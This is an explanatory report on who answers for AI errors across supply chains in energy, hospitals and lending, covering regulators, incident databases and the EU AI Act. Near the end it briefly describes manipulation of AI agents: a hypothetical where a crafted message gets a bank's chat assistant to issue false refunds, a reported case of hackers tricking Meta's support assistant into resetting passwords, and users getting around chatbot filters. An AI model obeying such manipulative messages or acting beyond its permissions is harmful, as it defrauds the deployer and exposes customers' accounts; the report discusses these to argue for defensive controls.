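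A utility, which delivers or sells electricity to homes and businesses, can use AI to predict storm damage, estimate when equipment will fail and help staff deal with customers, according to *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem. Energy traders use AI to look for market opportunities. An oil or gas company might use maintenance software on its pumps and compressors, and send drones to inspect places that are dangerous for people.

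| Use | A possible mistake | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Buying power at a bad price | The company loses money |
| Customer service | Overlooking a household that depends on medical equipment | Nobody warns the household before engineers cut the power for repairs |
| Maintenance | Missing a part that is about to fail | An outage, a fire or an explosion |
| Load forecasting | Predicting too little demand | Too few power stations are ready |
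| Control-room advice | Recommending the wrong response to a fault | Staff make the fault worse |
| Direct control of equipment | Shutting something down needlessly | The fault spreads to connected systems |

Even a tool that only gives advice can be dangerous. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, describes a hypothetical company that wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days in advance and reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Failing to notice that a generator is about to break down seems much worse.

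Developer ratings do not cover the kind of AI most often used close to the equipment. CISA explains that in control systems and on site, companies typically use predictive models trained for one narrow task, while they use large language models in their business offices. The maker of a load-forecasting model may therefore have no public safety grade.

### Binding rules for the North American grid

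The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can fine them. Grid operators must balance supply and demand, hold reserves and employ certified control-room staff, whether their forecasts come from an engineer or an AI model.

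NERC's most visible recent work related to AI concerns data centres' demand for electricity. In November 2026 it sent the commission proposed requirements for large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The draft covered sites that connect at 100 kilovolts or more and use at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). These rules could protect the grid from sudden changes in data centres' demand, but they don't apply to the AI that a grid operator uses in its control room.

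NERC's cybersecurity standards come closer. One of them, CIP-010, requires companies to keep a record, called a baseline, of the software, network ports and security patches on important control systems, and to authorise changes to it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change how the tool behaves without altering anything in the baseline. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with an interest in finding such problems, but the point is sound, because if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the forecasts can change while the utility's software stays the same. The example bank had the same problem with its loan screener.

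NERC publishes penalties for breaches of its operating standards and usually names the company. In 2020, NERC and the commission's staff decided to keep cybersecurity violations confidential because the details could help attackers. A breach of CIP-010 would therefore probably stay private.

### What CISA recommends for control systems

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and pumps. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because they can produce plausible but false information. CISA also wants companies to keep a person involved when AI controls equipment, and to set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI.

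CISA also says companies' contracts should require vendors to explain what the AI in their products does and where the model runs. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and customers should control when AI features are on or off. The example bank could use the same terms for its loan screener. If the vendor reported that its model misread foreign payslips, the bank could switch off automatic refusals while it checked the files.

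However, the guidance is voluntary. The oil company BP and several cybersecurity firms contributed to it, which probably made it more practical. CISA also acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computers, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. An auditor certifying an AI tool for a gas plant would therefore have few suitable standards to measure it against.

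### Britain's energy regulator

Ofgem has more power over individual companies. Its AI guidance, whose second version came out in May 2026, describes good practice and adds no new rules. But energy companies need licences with binding conditions, such as treating customers fairly. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching them, and it warns that using AI neither excuses a breach nor makes it less serious.

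Ofgem also considers it a well-established principle that a company can't outsource accountability for safety, security or fairness to its supplier. It advises companies to set out in contracts who bears which risk, but acknowledges that users of AI may have little say in its design and may rely heavily on what the developer tells them.

An early draft of Ofgem's guidance said that organisations "are expected to designate an AI officer". The trade association Energy UK (2025) objected that this was too prescriptive and asked Ofgem to write that companies "could" consider such measures. The current version says that companies should consider the benefits of appointing an AI officer, so a company could consider the idea, reject it and still have followed the guidance.

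Ofgem publishes decisions from its investigations, so the public may learn about a serious failure afterwards. The guidance doesn't provide for routine inspections of companies' AI or for a public score. Ofgem planned to ask for views in the summer of 2026 on AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as intended. (In the EU, the AI Act classes some AI that helps run critical infrastructure as high-risk.)

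### The 2024 framework for critical infrastructure

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security released a framework on what each company in the AI supply chain should do when a power grid, water system or other essential service uses AI. An advisory board of public officials and private companies drew it up. Organizations at each layer of the supply chain, civil society and public bodies took part, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

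The framework recommended that cloud hosts vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity. Developers were to build security into their models, test them for dangerous abilities, bias and other weaknesses, and support independent assessments of riskier ones. Companies that run infrastructure were to protect customers' data, tell the public how they use AI, monitor how well it performs, and share the results with developers. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) also lists a role for civil society.

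Sharing results is the most useful of these ideas for addressing the accountability gap. A utility is the first to see that a model underestimates demand on very cold days, but the developer may be the only one able to correct it.

The department meant the voluntary framework to complement President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same month. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework in March 2025. CISA kept part of the framework's approach in later guidance, where it tells companies to agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer and other suppliers. Each company has to negotiate that division itself, which is harder for a small utility than for BP.

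### A wrong load forecast

Suppose a grid operator buys its daily load forecast from a vendor that runs the model on the vendor's own computers. In November the vendor replaces the model with a new version that handles very cold weather badly. One day in January the new version predicts a peak of 9,400 MW for the following evening. The grid operator schedules enough power stations to meet that demand, plus a reserve of 500 MW in case one breaks down. Demand reaches 10,000 MW. The operator has used its entire reserve and is still 100 MW short, so it has to find more power quickly or cut off some customers.

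| Check | Would it catch the error in time? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before purchase | No | The vendor has since replaced the model |
| Change control under CIP-010 | Probably not | The grid operator's own software hasn't changed |
| Monitoring for cyberattacks | No | Nobody attacked the system |
| Average monthly error | No | One bad day hardly affects it |
| A second forecast by another method | Probably | The two forecasts would disagree |
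| Review by an engineer | Perhaps | It depends on experience and on trust in the model |
| Comparison with actual demand during the day | Yes, but late | Only stations that start quickly can help |
| Investigation afterwards | No | The shortage has already happened |

The monthly average would hide a large error on the cold day. If the forecast is wrong by 1.5% on 29 days and by 6% on the cold day, the average error for the month is 1.65%, which would give a manager no reason to worry.

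A second forecast would be much more useful. Suppose the operator still runs its old statistical model, which predicts 9,900 MW. The 500 MW difference between the two forecasts should set off an alarm the day before, when there is still time to start a power station that needs 12 hours to warm up. Ofgem suggests combining AI with traditional forecasting models, and the operator could use CISA's thresholds to decide when to go back to the old model. But neither agency requires a second forecast, and it wouldn't reveal the error if both models relied on the same mistaken weather report.

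An engineer might also remember a similar evening and question the figure. But an engineer who has accepted 300 good forecasts in a row will probably accept the next one too. Ofgem warns that people can trust AI too much, and CISA warns that they can lose the skills to work without it.

If the shortage leads to a breach of NERC's standards, the grid operator is responsible. That seems fair, because the operator could have prevented the shortage by running its old model alongside the new one. The software vendor could have prevented the error by testing its new version on past cold days. But the standards don't apply to the vendor, so it may face no consequences except under its contract with the operator.

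### Medical devices and other hospital software

In hospitals, the strictest checks apply to companies whose AI products count as medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, which include software meant to diagnose or treat disease. A company normally needs the FDA's permission before selling a program that finds strokes on brain scans, and it must then report serious injuries linked to it. The FDA publishes its decisions, so a hospital can look up whether the agency has cleared a product and for what purpose.

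The FDA doesn't approve how each hospital uses the software. One hospital may have a radiologist examine every scan promptly, while another using the same cleared software may wait until the next morning to examine scans that the software marks as normal.

US law doesn't count many other tools as medical devices, including most administrative software and some programs that advise doctors and let them review the reasons for the advice. A general-purpose model that drafts letters or summarises meetings would normally fall outside the FDA's rules. But the rules depend largely on what the maker intends the product for, so a doctor could ask the same model for a diagnosis even though no regulator has tested it for that purpose.

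Hospitals also use models that predict, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. MedTech Dive reports that some of these aren't regulated as medical devices, and that a large study of hospitals' predictive models couldn't show how many were regulated. For models outside the FDA's rules, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks whether they work on its patients.

### Certifying how a hospital uses AI

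The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, has started to assess how hospitals use AI. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The recommendations include testing tools locally and monitoring them, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). The guidance also covers the reporting of safety events and isn't binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues.

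In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a certificate based on this work. The standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The coalition published detailed playbooks to go with them, which include advice on overseeing outside vendors.

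This programme is closer to a grade for a deployer than anything available for banks or energy companies, because an outside organisation assesses a named hospital's procedures. But Hooper Lundy & Bookman point out that it doesn't certify individual AI products or judge whether a use is appropriate. A certified hospital could have a good committee, trained staff and a sound monitoring plan, and still use a model that works badly on its older patients until monitoring detects the problem.

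The certificate is also voluntary. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one. The programme is so new that a careful hospital may not have applied.

### How many hospitals test the models they use

A model trained on patients at large city hospitals may work less well at a small rural one. A hospital can test for this without seeing the model's weights, by running the model on last year's records and comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients.

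Two analyses of the American Hospital Association's surveys differ on how often this happens. The University of Minnesota describes a study of 2,425 hospitals in 2023, about 65% of which used predictive models. The 2024 figures come from *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review and from HIT Consultant.

| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested predictive models for accuracy | 61% | 82% |
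| Tested them for bias | 44% | 74% |
| Monitored them after introduction | No figure | 79% |

A rise of 30 percentage points in one year for bias tests is hard to believe, though hospitals may well be testing more. The two analyses may have counted different things. For example, one may have counted any test, while the other counted only tests on the hospital's own patients. The figures also rely on hospitals' descriptions of their own practices.

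The figures in the table combine models that hospitals bought with models they built. In 2024, 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic patient records, 52% used models from other outside companies, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. In the 2023 study, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The share of hospitals that test the models they buy is therefore probably lower than the table's totals. The researchers think that building and testing models take similar skills. This makes sense, and it means that the hospitals most dependent on a vendor are often the least able to check its product.

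Small hospitals are also less likely to use these models. HIT Consultant reports that in 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. As more independent hospitals adopt the technology, the share of adopters that test it could fall even if no hospital becomes less careful.

Administrative tools may get too little attention as well. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the use of AI for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year. The 2023 study suggests that some hospitals may wrongly consider such tools less risky than clinical ones. For example, a scheduling model that predicts certain patients will miss their appointments could lead a hospital to double-book them, making them wait longer for care.

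### How the two sectors compare with banking

| | US banks | North American grid | British energy companies | US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the deployer? | Federal and state examiners | NERC and its regional partners | Ofgem | The Joint Commission, if the hospital applies for its AI certificate |
| Against what standard? | Banking and consumer law, plus non-binding guidance on models | Binding reliability and cybersecurity standards, not written for AI | Binding licence conditions, plus non-binding AI guidance | Voluntary standards for AI governance |
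| Is the result public? | Rarely, apart from formal enforcement actions | Usually for operating breaches, not for cybersecurity ones | Decisions from investigations | The certificate, but little about how each tool performs |

Bank examiners can look most closely at how a company uses AI, but they disclose the least about what they find. Energy regulators focus more on results, which suits a power grid because blackouts are obvious. Rules about results give less protection to a customer whose supplier uses AI to put her on the wrong tariff, because she may never notice.

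Some of the products hospitals buy face the strictest checks, but outside checks on how hospitals use AI are the weakest. Harm from AI is also hard to recognise in hospitals, because when a patient gets worse after a model rated her as low-risk, her existing illness may be the cause. She can find out whether the FDA cleared the software that read her scan, but she would normally have to ask the hospital whether it had tested the model that rated her.

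## Tracing a harm to the deployer or the developer

Suppose a self-employed translator applies to the example bank for a loan in September. The screener scores her 38, and the bank automatically refuses her because its threshold is 40. When she complains, an employee opens her file for the first time and sees that the screener recorded her annual income as $31,000, while her latest tax return shows $52,000. With that figure she would have scored 55, and a loan officer would have looked at her application.

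The translator earned only $10,000 the year before, when she was starting her business, and the average of the two years is exactly $31,000. The screener may therefore have read both returns correctly and averaged them because somebody told it to. The more obvious explanation, that the model misread the tax return, would point to the developer.

### Working backwards from the refusal

The employee starts with the output, the income figure and the score. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies that build an AI service into their own systems often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. The bank can therefore show that it refused the translator based on the $31,000 figure, but it may not be able to show where that figure came from.

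The next thing to check is the instructions the model received with her documents. If the vendor told the model to average two years of income, the model followed its instructions and the vendor chose the rule, perhaps at the bank's request. Other companies in the chain may have added instructions too. These are hard to trace because, as *Position is Power* (2025) notes, each organisation can see only its own instructions, even though the others' can change the result considerably.

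The screener also looks up passages in the bank's lending guide and adds them to the model's input. An old edition of the guide may have said to average two years, while the current one uses the latest year. If the model received the old passage, the vendor may have failed to update its copy, or the bank may have left the outdated file in the folder.

The instructions may instead have said only "extract annual income". When the bank tested the screener in March, the model returned the latest year's income. The developer has since released a new version, which averages income across years when it varies a lot. Unless someone recorded the model version with each decision, the bank can't tell whether the version it tested processed the translator's application.

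The bank controls the last two steps, the threshold and the human review. If the bank raised the threshold from 35 to 40 in August, the translator would have reached a loan officer if she had applied a month earlier, even with the wrong income. Nobody opened her file before the refusal, so there is no human review to examine. For an applicant who scored 45, the bank would have the officer's decision, but perhaps no record of whether the officer read the tax returns or only the score.

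| Record | Who holds it | Is it normally kept for each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Bank and vendor | Usually |
| Instructions to the model | Vendor; other companies hold any they added | Often not |
| Retrieved documents | Vendor; the bank has the originals | Often not |
| Model version | Developer; the vendor, if it records the version label | Often not |
| Threshold | Bank | Often only the current setting |
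| Human review | Bank | The decision probably, the reasons less often |

The causes can also combine. For example, a vague instruction may do no harm until the developer changes the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes it as legally incoherent to hold one company responsible for an entire outcome when several contributed to it. That may be right, but the translator still needs someone to answer her complaint.

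### The accountability horizon

A company in an AI supply chain usually knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but knows little about anyone further away. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the company's "accountability horizon". The example bank knows its vendor and probably knows which developer's model the vendor uses. It may not know that another firm converts photographed documents into text before the model reads them. The developer sees requests from a vendor or cloud host and may not know that they concern loans.

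The chain can also differ between applicants. A photographed tax return might pass through the text-conversion firm, while a digital one goes straight to the model. The bank might need to trace the translator's own documents to find out which companies handled them.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the horizon undermines risk assessment, because a good assessment requires knowing both how one company built the model and how another uses it, and often nobody knows both. They conclude that governing AI through risk management is arguably inappropriate in such cases. This seems too pessimistic for the bank, which can test the finished screener on old applications without knowing who built each part. Such tests can find errors, but the horizon makes their causes much harder to find.

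Cobbe and colleagues also suggest ways for companies to see further along the supply chain. AI suppliers could ask new customers how they intend to use the service, as banks already do with theirs, and companies could track data as it passes along the chain. But questioning customers reveals only a step or two more, and the researchers don't expect the difficulties to be easy to overcome.

More recent evidence suggests the problem remains. Cen and colleagues identified about 9,700 organisations in their map of the AI supply chain, but fewer than half appeared in three or more entries. Public documents leave out private deals, so the map could miss companies such as a small vendor that sells loan software to banks.

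In an IBM survey from June 2026, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in the finding. But Piernot describes a similar mismatch in the EU, where the law is becoming clearer about which organisation has a duty to explain a decision, even though that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so.

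### How incident databases record who was involved

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people or organisations allegedly harmed. Its entry on unstable working hours, for example, lists Kronos, which made the scheduling software, as the developer, Starbucks as the deployer and Starbucks employees as the harmed party.

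One company can appear in all these fields. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists the company as developer in the case of a lawyer who cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. It lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer in the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers. OpenAI is also listed as a harmed party where users got around ChatGPT's filters. The entries aren't always consistent. When a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for $1, the database listed ChatGPT as a deployer, although ChatGPT is a product and the dealer had deployed the chatbot.

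*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives the clearest count by role, covering the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The developer and the deployer were the same in almost 45% of them. In another 9.4% neither was known, and most of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. At least one of 16 large technology companies was a developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents.

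An MIT project now classifies 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* An older version of the project's website, *AI Incident Tracker*, says the developer was unknown in almost half of incidents. The 9.4% covers only cases where the deployer was also unknown, so the two figures are consistent. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%.

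*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and recorded the roles more precisely. It used the EU AI Act's term "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and added "upstream provider" for whoever supplied the part that failed. In the translator's case, the bank would be the deployer and the vendor would be the provider. The developer would be the upstream provider only if the model was the part that failed, and a news story would rarely contain enough detail to settle that.

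Deployers also seem to be harder to identify than providers. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models do the coding and measured agreement between them on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In three runs, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 on who the provider was, but between 0.66 and 0.84 on who the deployer was.

Allmendinger and colleagues then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had given US investors. Companies had already warned about the type of risk involved in 58% of cases where they had only provided the system, but in just 24% of cases where they had only deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI, such as a supplier changing the system without telling them.

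A company can be named in an incident database without answering for the harm. In incidents where a business had used a large developer's language model, Richards and colleagues found no official response from either company. In other cases, the companies blamed each other. After a hospital found that a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could "tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

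### Why incident counts can't rank deployers

Raw incident counts can make a large deployer look less safe than a small one even when its incident rate is far lower. Suppose a large payments company makes 100 million automated decisions a year and has ten incidents in a database, while a small lender makes 10,000 decisions and has two. The payments company has five times as many incidents, but it has one for every 10 million decisions, while the lender has one for every 5,000, so the lender's rate is 2,000 times higher.

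Chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference between the two companies' rates, although two incidents are a small sample and the lender may have been unlucky. The lowest rate in the lender's 95% confidence interval is more than 100 times the highest rate in the payments company's.

Dividing incident counts by the number of decisions doesn't make companies comparable, because the databases miss a larger share of some companies' incidents than of others'. Suppose a famous bank and an obscure one each make a million decisions. Journalists follow the famous bank closely and report half of its harmful errors, which gives it ten incidents. They report only one in a hundred of the obscure bank's, which gives it two. The famous bank has then made 20 harmful errors and the obscure one 200.

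This kind of bias is probably strong. Richards and colleagues point out that news coverage favours surprising or controversial events, that the database's reports are almost all in English, and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. The translator's refusal is neither surprising nor controversial, and even the bank wouldn't have known about it if she hadn't complained. Companies rarely disclose such cases voluntarily. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents to investors.

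The databases are still useful for showing that a type of harm happens. A database probably gives a reasonable minimum count for most harms, even if it counts some incidents twice, because so many go unreported, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Better data exists inside the companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive records about their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse incidents that a company keeps to itself.

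### Who should have the final say

Even with perfect records, companies could disagree about which of them should have made a decision. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) proposes that developers should decide what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, because they are the first to see dangerous abilities. Wang would give the deployer the final say over any important action in its own business, because it knows the circumstances and bears most of the consequences. If a bank's AI agent is about to send a confidential file to a law firm, for instance, the developer can't know whether the bank has approved that firm.

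Wang contrasts this with a view associated with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which developers have the decisive authority. But the two views are closer than Wang suggests, because the proposals cited from Amodei concern testing models and blocking unsafe releases, and would not have Anthropic approve a bank's loans. The paper also favours a particular system for approving and recording agents' actions, and Wang acknowledges being close to that system and at risk of bias as a result.

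A serious objection is that many deployers know too little to use this authority well. A model may have weaknesses that only the developer's tests reveal, and a small lender may have no employee who can assess them. Wang answers that developers should give better warnings and build in minimum safeguards, while deployers keep the decision. This depends on deployers receiving the warnings, which is a problem when a developer updates a model without telling them.

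Suppose the update changed the translator's result. Formally, the bank had the final say over her refusal, because it set the threshold and could have sent every low score to a loan officer. But it set that threshold when the model used the latest year's income. The developer's update meant that she was refused automatically instead of being referred to a loan officer, without anyone at the bank deciding on that change.

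Wang's division therefore works only if developers announce changes and let customers keep the old version long enough to test the new one. If the bank ignored such a notice, the refusal would be mostly its own fault, but if the vendor failed to pass the notice on, the vendor would bear much of the blame. If there was no notice, the bank would still be at fault for refusing people without reading their applications, but it could hardly be blamed for failing to retest a model it didn't know had changed. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI suppliers' contracts often allow the supplier to change a service at will.

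The division works better for an agent with access to payments. Suppose the bank lets its chat assistant refund fees of up to $50 without approval. Fraudsters discover a message that gets the assistant to refund fees they never paid, and 400 false claims of $45 cost the bank $18,000 overnight. The developer could have trained the model to resist such messages better, but it can't guarantee that the model will resist them all. The bank could have capped total refunds at $1,000 a day, or made its payment system check that the customer had paid the fee. Those controls would still work after a silent update, because refunds go through the bank's own system.

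A similar attack happened at Meta in April 2026, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Hackers tricked the company's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. Meta had both built and deployed the assistant, so there was no outside developer to blame. If a bank had bought such an assistant, the developer could blame the permissions the bank had granted, and the bank could blame the model's vulnerability to manipulation. Both arguments would be reasonable, but the bank could have limited the damage on its own by restricting those permissions.

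### Records that would settle most disputes

Most disputes like the translator's would be short if the companies recorded which model version made each decision, kept dated notices of every change, and logged everything the model received and returned. The log would show whether anyone had told the model to average her income. The other records would show whether the model had changed since March and who knew about it. Some laws already require certain companies to keep logs or report serious incidents, but to settle a dispute between companies, the records have to cover every company involved.

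*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces an incident report form that covers much of this information, including the model's name and version, how the company had set it up, which other systems it interacted with, and whom the incident affected. But the form covers only systems known to the person reporting, so a bank that has never heard of the text-conversion firm would leave it out.

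Version identifiers take little effort to provide and reveal almost nothing confidential. To be useful, they should cover the instructions, the lending guide and the threshold as well as the model. Change notices are also easy to provide, but a developer may not want to describe a change in detail if competitors or attackers could learn from it. If a notice mentioned only "general improvements", the bank would at least know to retest.

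Full logs are much more intrusive. If the bank processes 10,000 applications a year and keeps the logs for seven years, it will hold financial details from 70,000 applications. It probably has to keep many of those documents anyway, so the greater danger is that extra copies held by the vendor, the cloud host or the developer will leak. Chat logs can be more intrusive still, because customers who ask for more time to pay may explain that they are ill or getting divorced. Deleting logs quickly protects these people, but if the vendor deletes them after 30 days and the translator complains after 60, the best evidence will be gone. A sensible compromise would be for the bank to keep the only full copy, restrict access to it, and delete it once the time for complaints has passed.

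Trade secrecy is mainly a problem for the vendor, whose instructions and scoring formula may be most of what it sells. The vendor could give the bank a digital fingerprint of them, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The bank couldn't work out the instructions from the code. In a dispute, the vendor would show the text to an independent expert, who could recompute the code and confirm that these were the instructions in force in September.

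Even complete records would not settle every dispute. If the vendor's instruction was vague and the developer's new version interpreted it differently from the old one, the log would show that both contributed to the translator's refusal. The vendor could argue that the developer should have announced the change, and the developer could argue that the vendor should have specified which year's income it wanted.

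## How AI statutes divide duties between providers and deployers

Some statutes specify who has to test an AI system, supervise it and explain its decisions, so a bank and its suppliers have less to argue about after a mistake like the translator's. The EU AI Act divides these duties in the most detail, but its rules that matter most for the loan screener don't apply until December 2027. Several American states regulate only the developers of the most capable models, while Colorado also regulates companies that use AI for important decisions about people.

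### Roles and dates under the EU AI Act

A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. For the loan screener, the vendor is the provider of the system, the developer is the provider of the model inside it, and the bank is the deployer. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is for use in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American bank that screens applicants in Ireland would therefore have to comply.

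The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The list of these systems includes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, so it covers the loan screener but normally not the chat assistant.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* compares the old and new timetables.

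| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duty to improve staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | EU powers to enforce those duties; duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
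| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a vendor puts a type of system on the EU market before the rules apply, neither the vendor nor its private customers have to comply until the design changes significantly. Even copies sold after the deadline are exempt. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch its loan screener by 1 December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

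That would be hard with a hosted model, because the developer eventually retires the old version. Switching to a new model that lowers the scores of self-employed applicants looks like a significant change to the screener, but a vendor could argue that it only replaced one component.

### What the bank will have to do

If the screener isn't exempt, the bank will have several duties under Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its amended form:

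- **Instructions.** The bank has to use the screener as the vendor's instructions direct.
- **Human oversight.** It has to put people in charge who have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the screener.
- **Input data.** Where it controls the data going in, it has to make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Monitoring.** It has to watch how the screener performs. If using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank has to stop and inform the vendor and the authorities.
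- **Logs.** It has to keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months.
- **Notices.** It has to tell applicants that it uses the screener to make decisions about them or to help make them.

The vendor's instructions could decide whether the bank may refuse everyone who scores below 40. If they call for a loan officer to check each refusal, automatic refusals would breach Article 26. If they don't, the bank has more room, because the Act requires capable people to oversee the system but not to approve every decision. The bank might argue that a manager who checks a sample of refusals is enough. (EU data protection law separately allows an applicant to ask for a person to reconsider a fully automated refusal.)

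A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the duty to monitor its AI. This spares it from doing the same work twice, but its monitoring will only be as good as those rules require.

The bank has to keep logs only if they are under its control. If the screener runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor has to keep the logs. The duty to keep logs doesn't cover the developer's own records of the model, since the developer isn't the provider of the high-risk system.

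The bank has to report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities. These are broadly deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single misread tax return is very unlikely to qualify, but a sudden fall in one ethnic group's scores might if it amounted to illegal discrimination.

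Two changes from July 2026 already affect the bank. It previously had to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough, but now it only has to take measures to support their learning. It may also now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in its systems if it has no other effective way to do so, though the amendment states that this permission creates no obligation to look.

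### The impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank therefore has to do the assessment even though it is a private company.

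The bank must describe how it will use the screener and how often, which groups of people the screener is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to them. The bank must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the authorities on a template from the EU's AI Office.

Article 27 requires descriptions but no tests. A conscientious bank would list self-employed applicants as an affected group and also test the screener on their files. Without that test, the bank could truthfully write that a loan officer reviews all scores between 40 and 70, and never discover that the screener averages people's incomes. The bank must also update the assessment if it considers that something has changed, but it can't do so if nobody tells it about a model update.

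Article 27 leaves out much of the AI used in energy and hospitals. It exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure, so a grid operator doesn't have to assess how AI that manages households' energy supply affects them. It also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a public hospital would have to assess a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but not one that looks for strokes on brain scans.

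### What the developer must pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build systems on the model. The documentation includes the tasks the model can do, its usage policy, the format of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. It must let those companies understand the model's abilities and limits and comply with the Act. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from this requirement, unless the model is one of the most capable.

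The vendor then writes instructions for the bank that cover the screener's accuracy, its known risks and how a person can oversee it. Article 53 gives the bank no right to the developer's documentation. If the developer knows that its model tends to average incomes that vary a lot, the bank will find out only if the developer tells the vendor and the vendor includes it in the instructions. The developer must keep its documentation current, but Article 53 doesn't expressly require it to warn anyone before it changes the model.

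Providers of the most capable models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider has to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from these companies and fine them since August 2026. Within weeks, the European Commission had sent out its first requests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them, according to an interview in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

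National authorities supervise most deployers, and the authority for a bank's lending will normally be the financial supervisor. If a model update caused the bank to refuse the translator a loan, the AI Office would be responsible for the developer and the financial supervisor for the bank, so they would have to work together to trace the error between the two companies.

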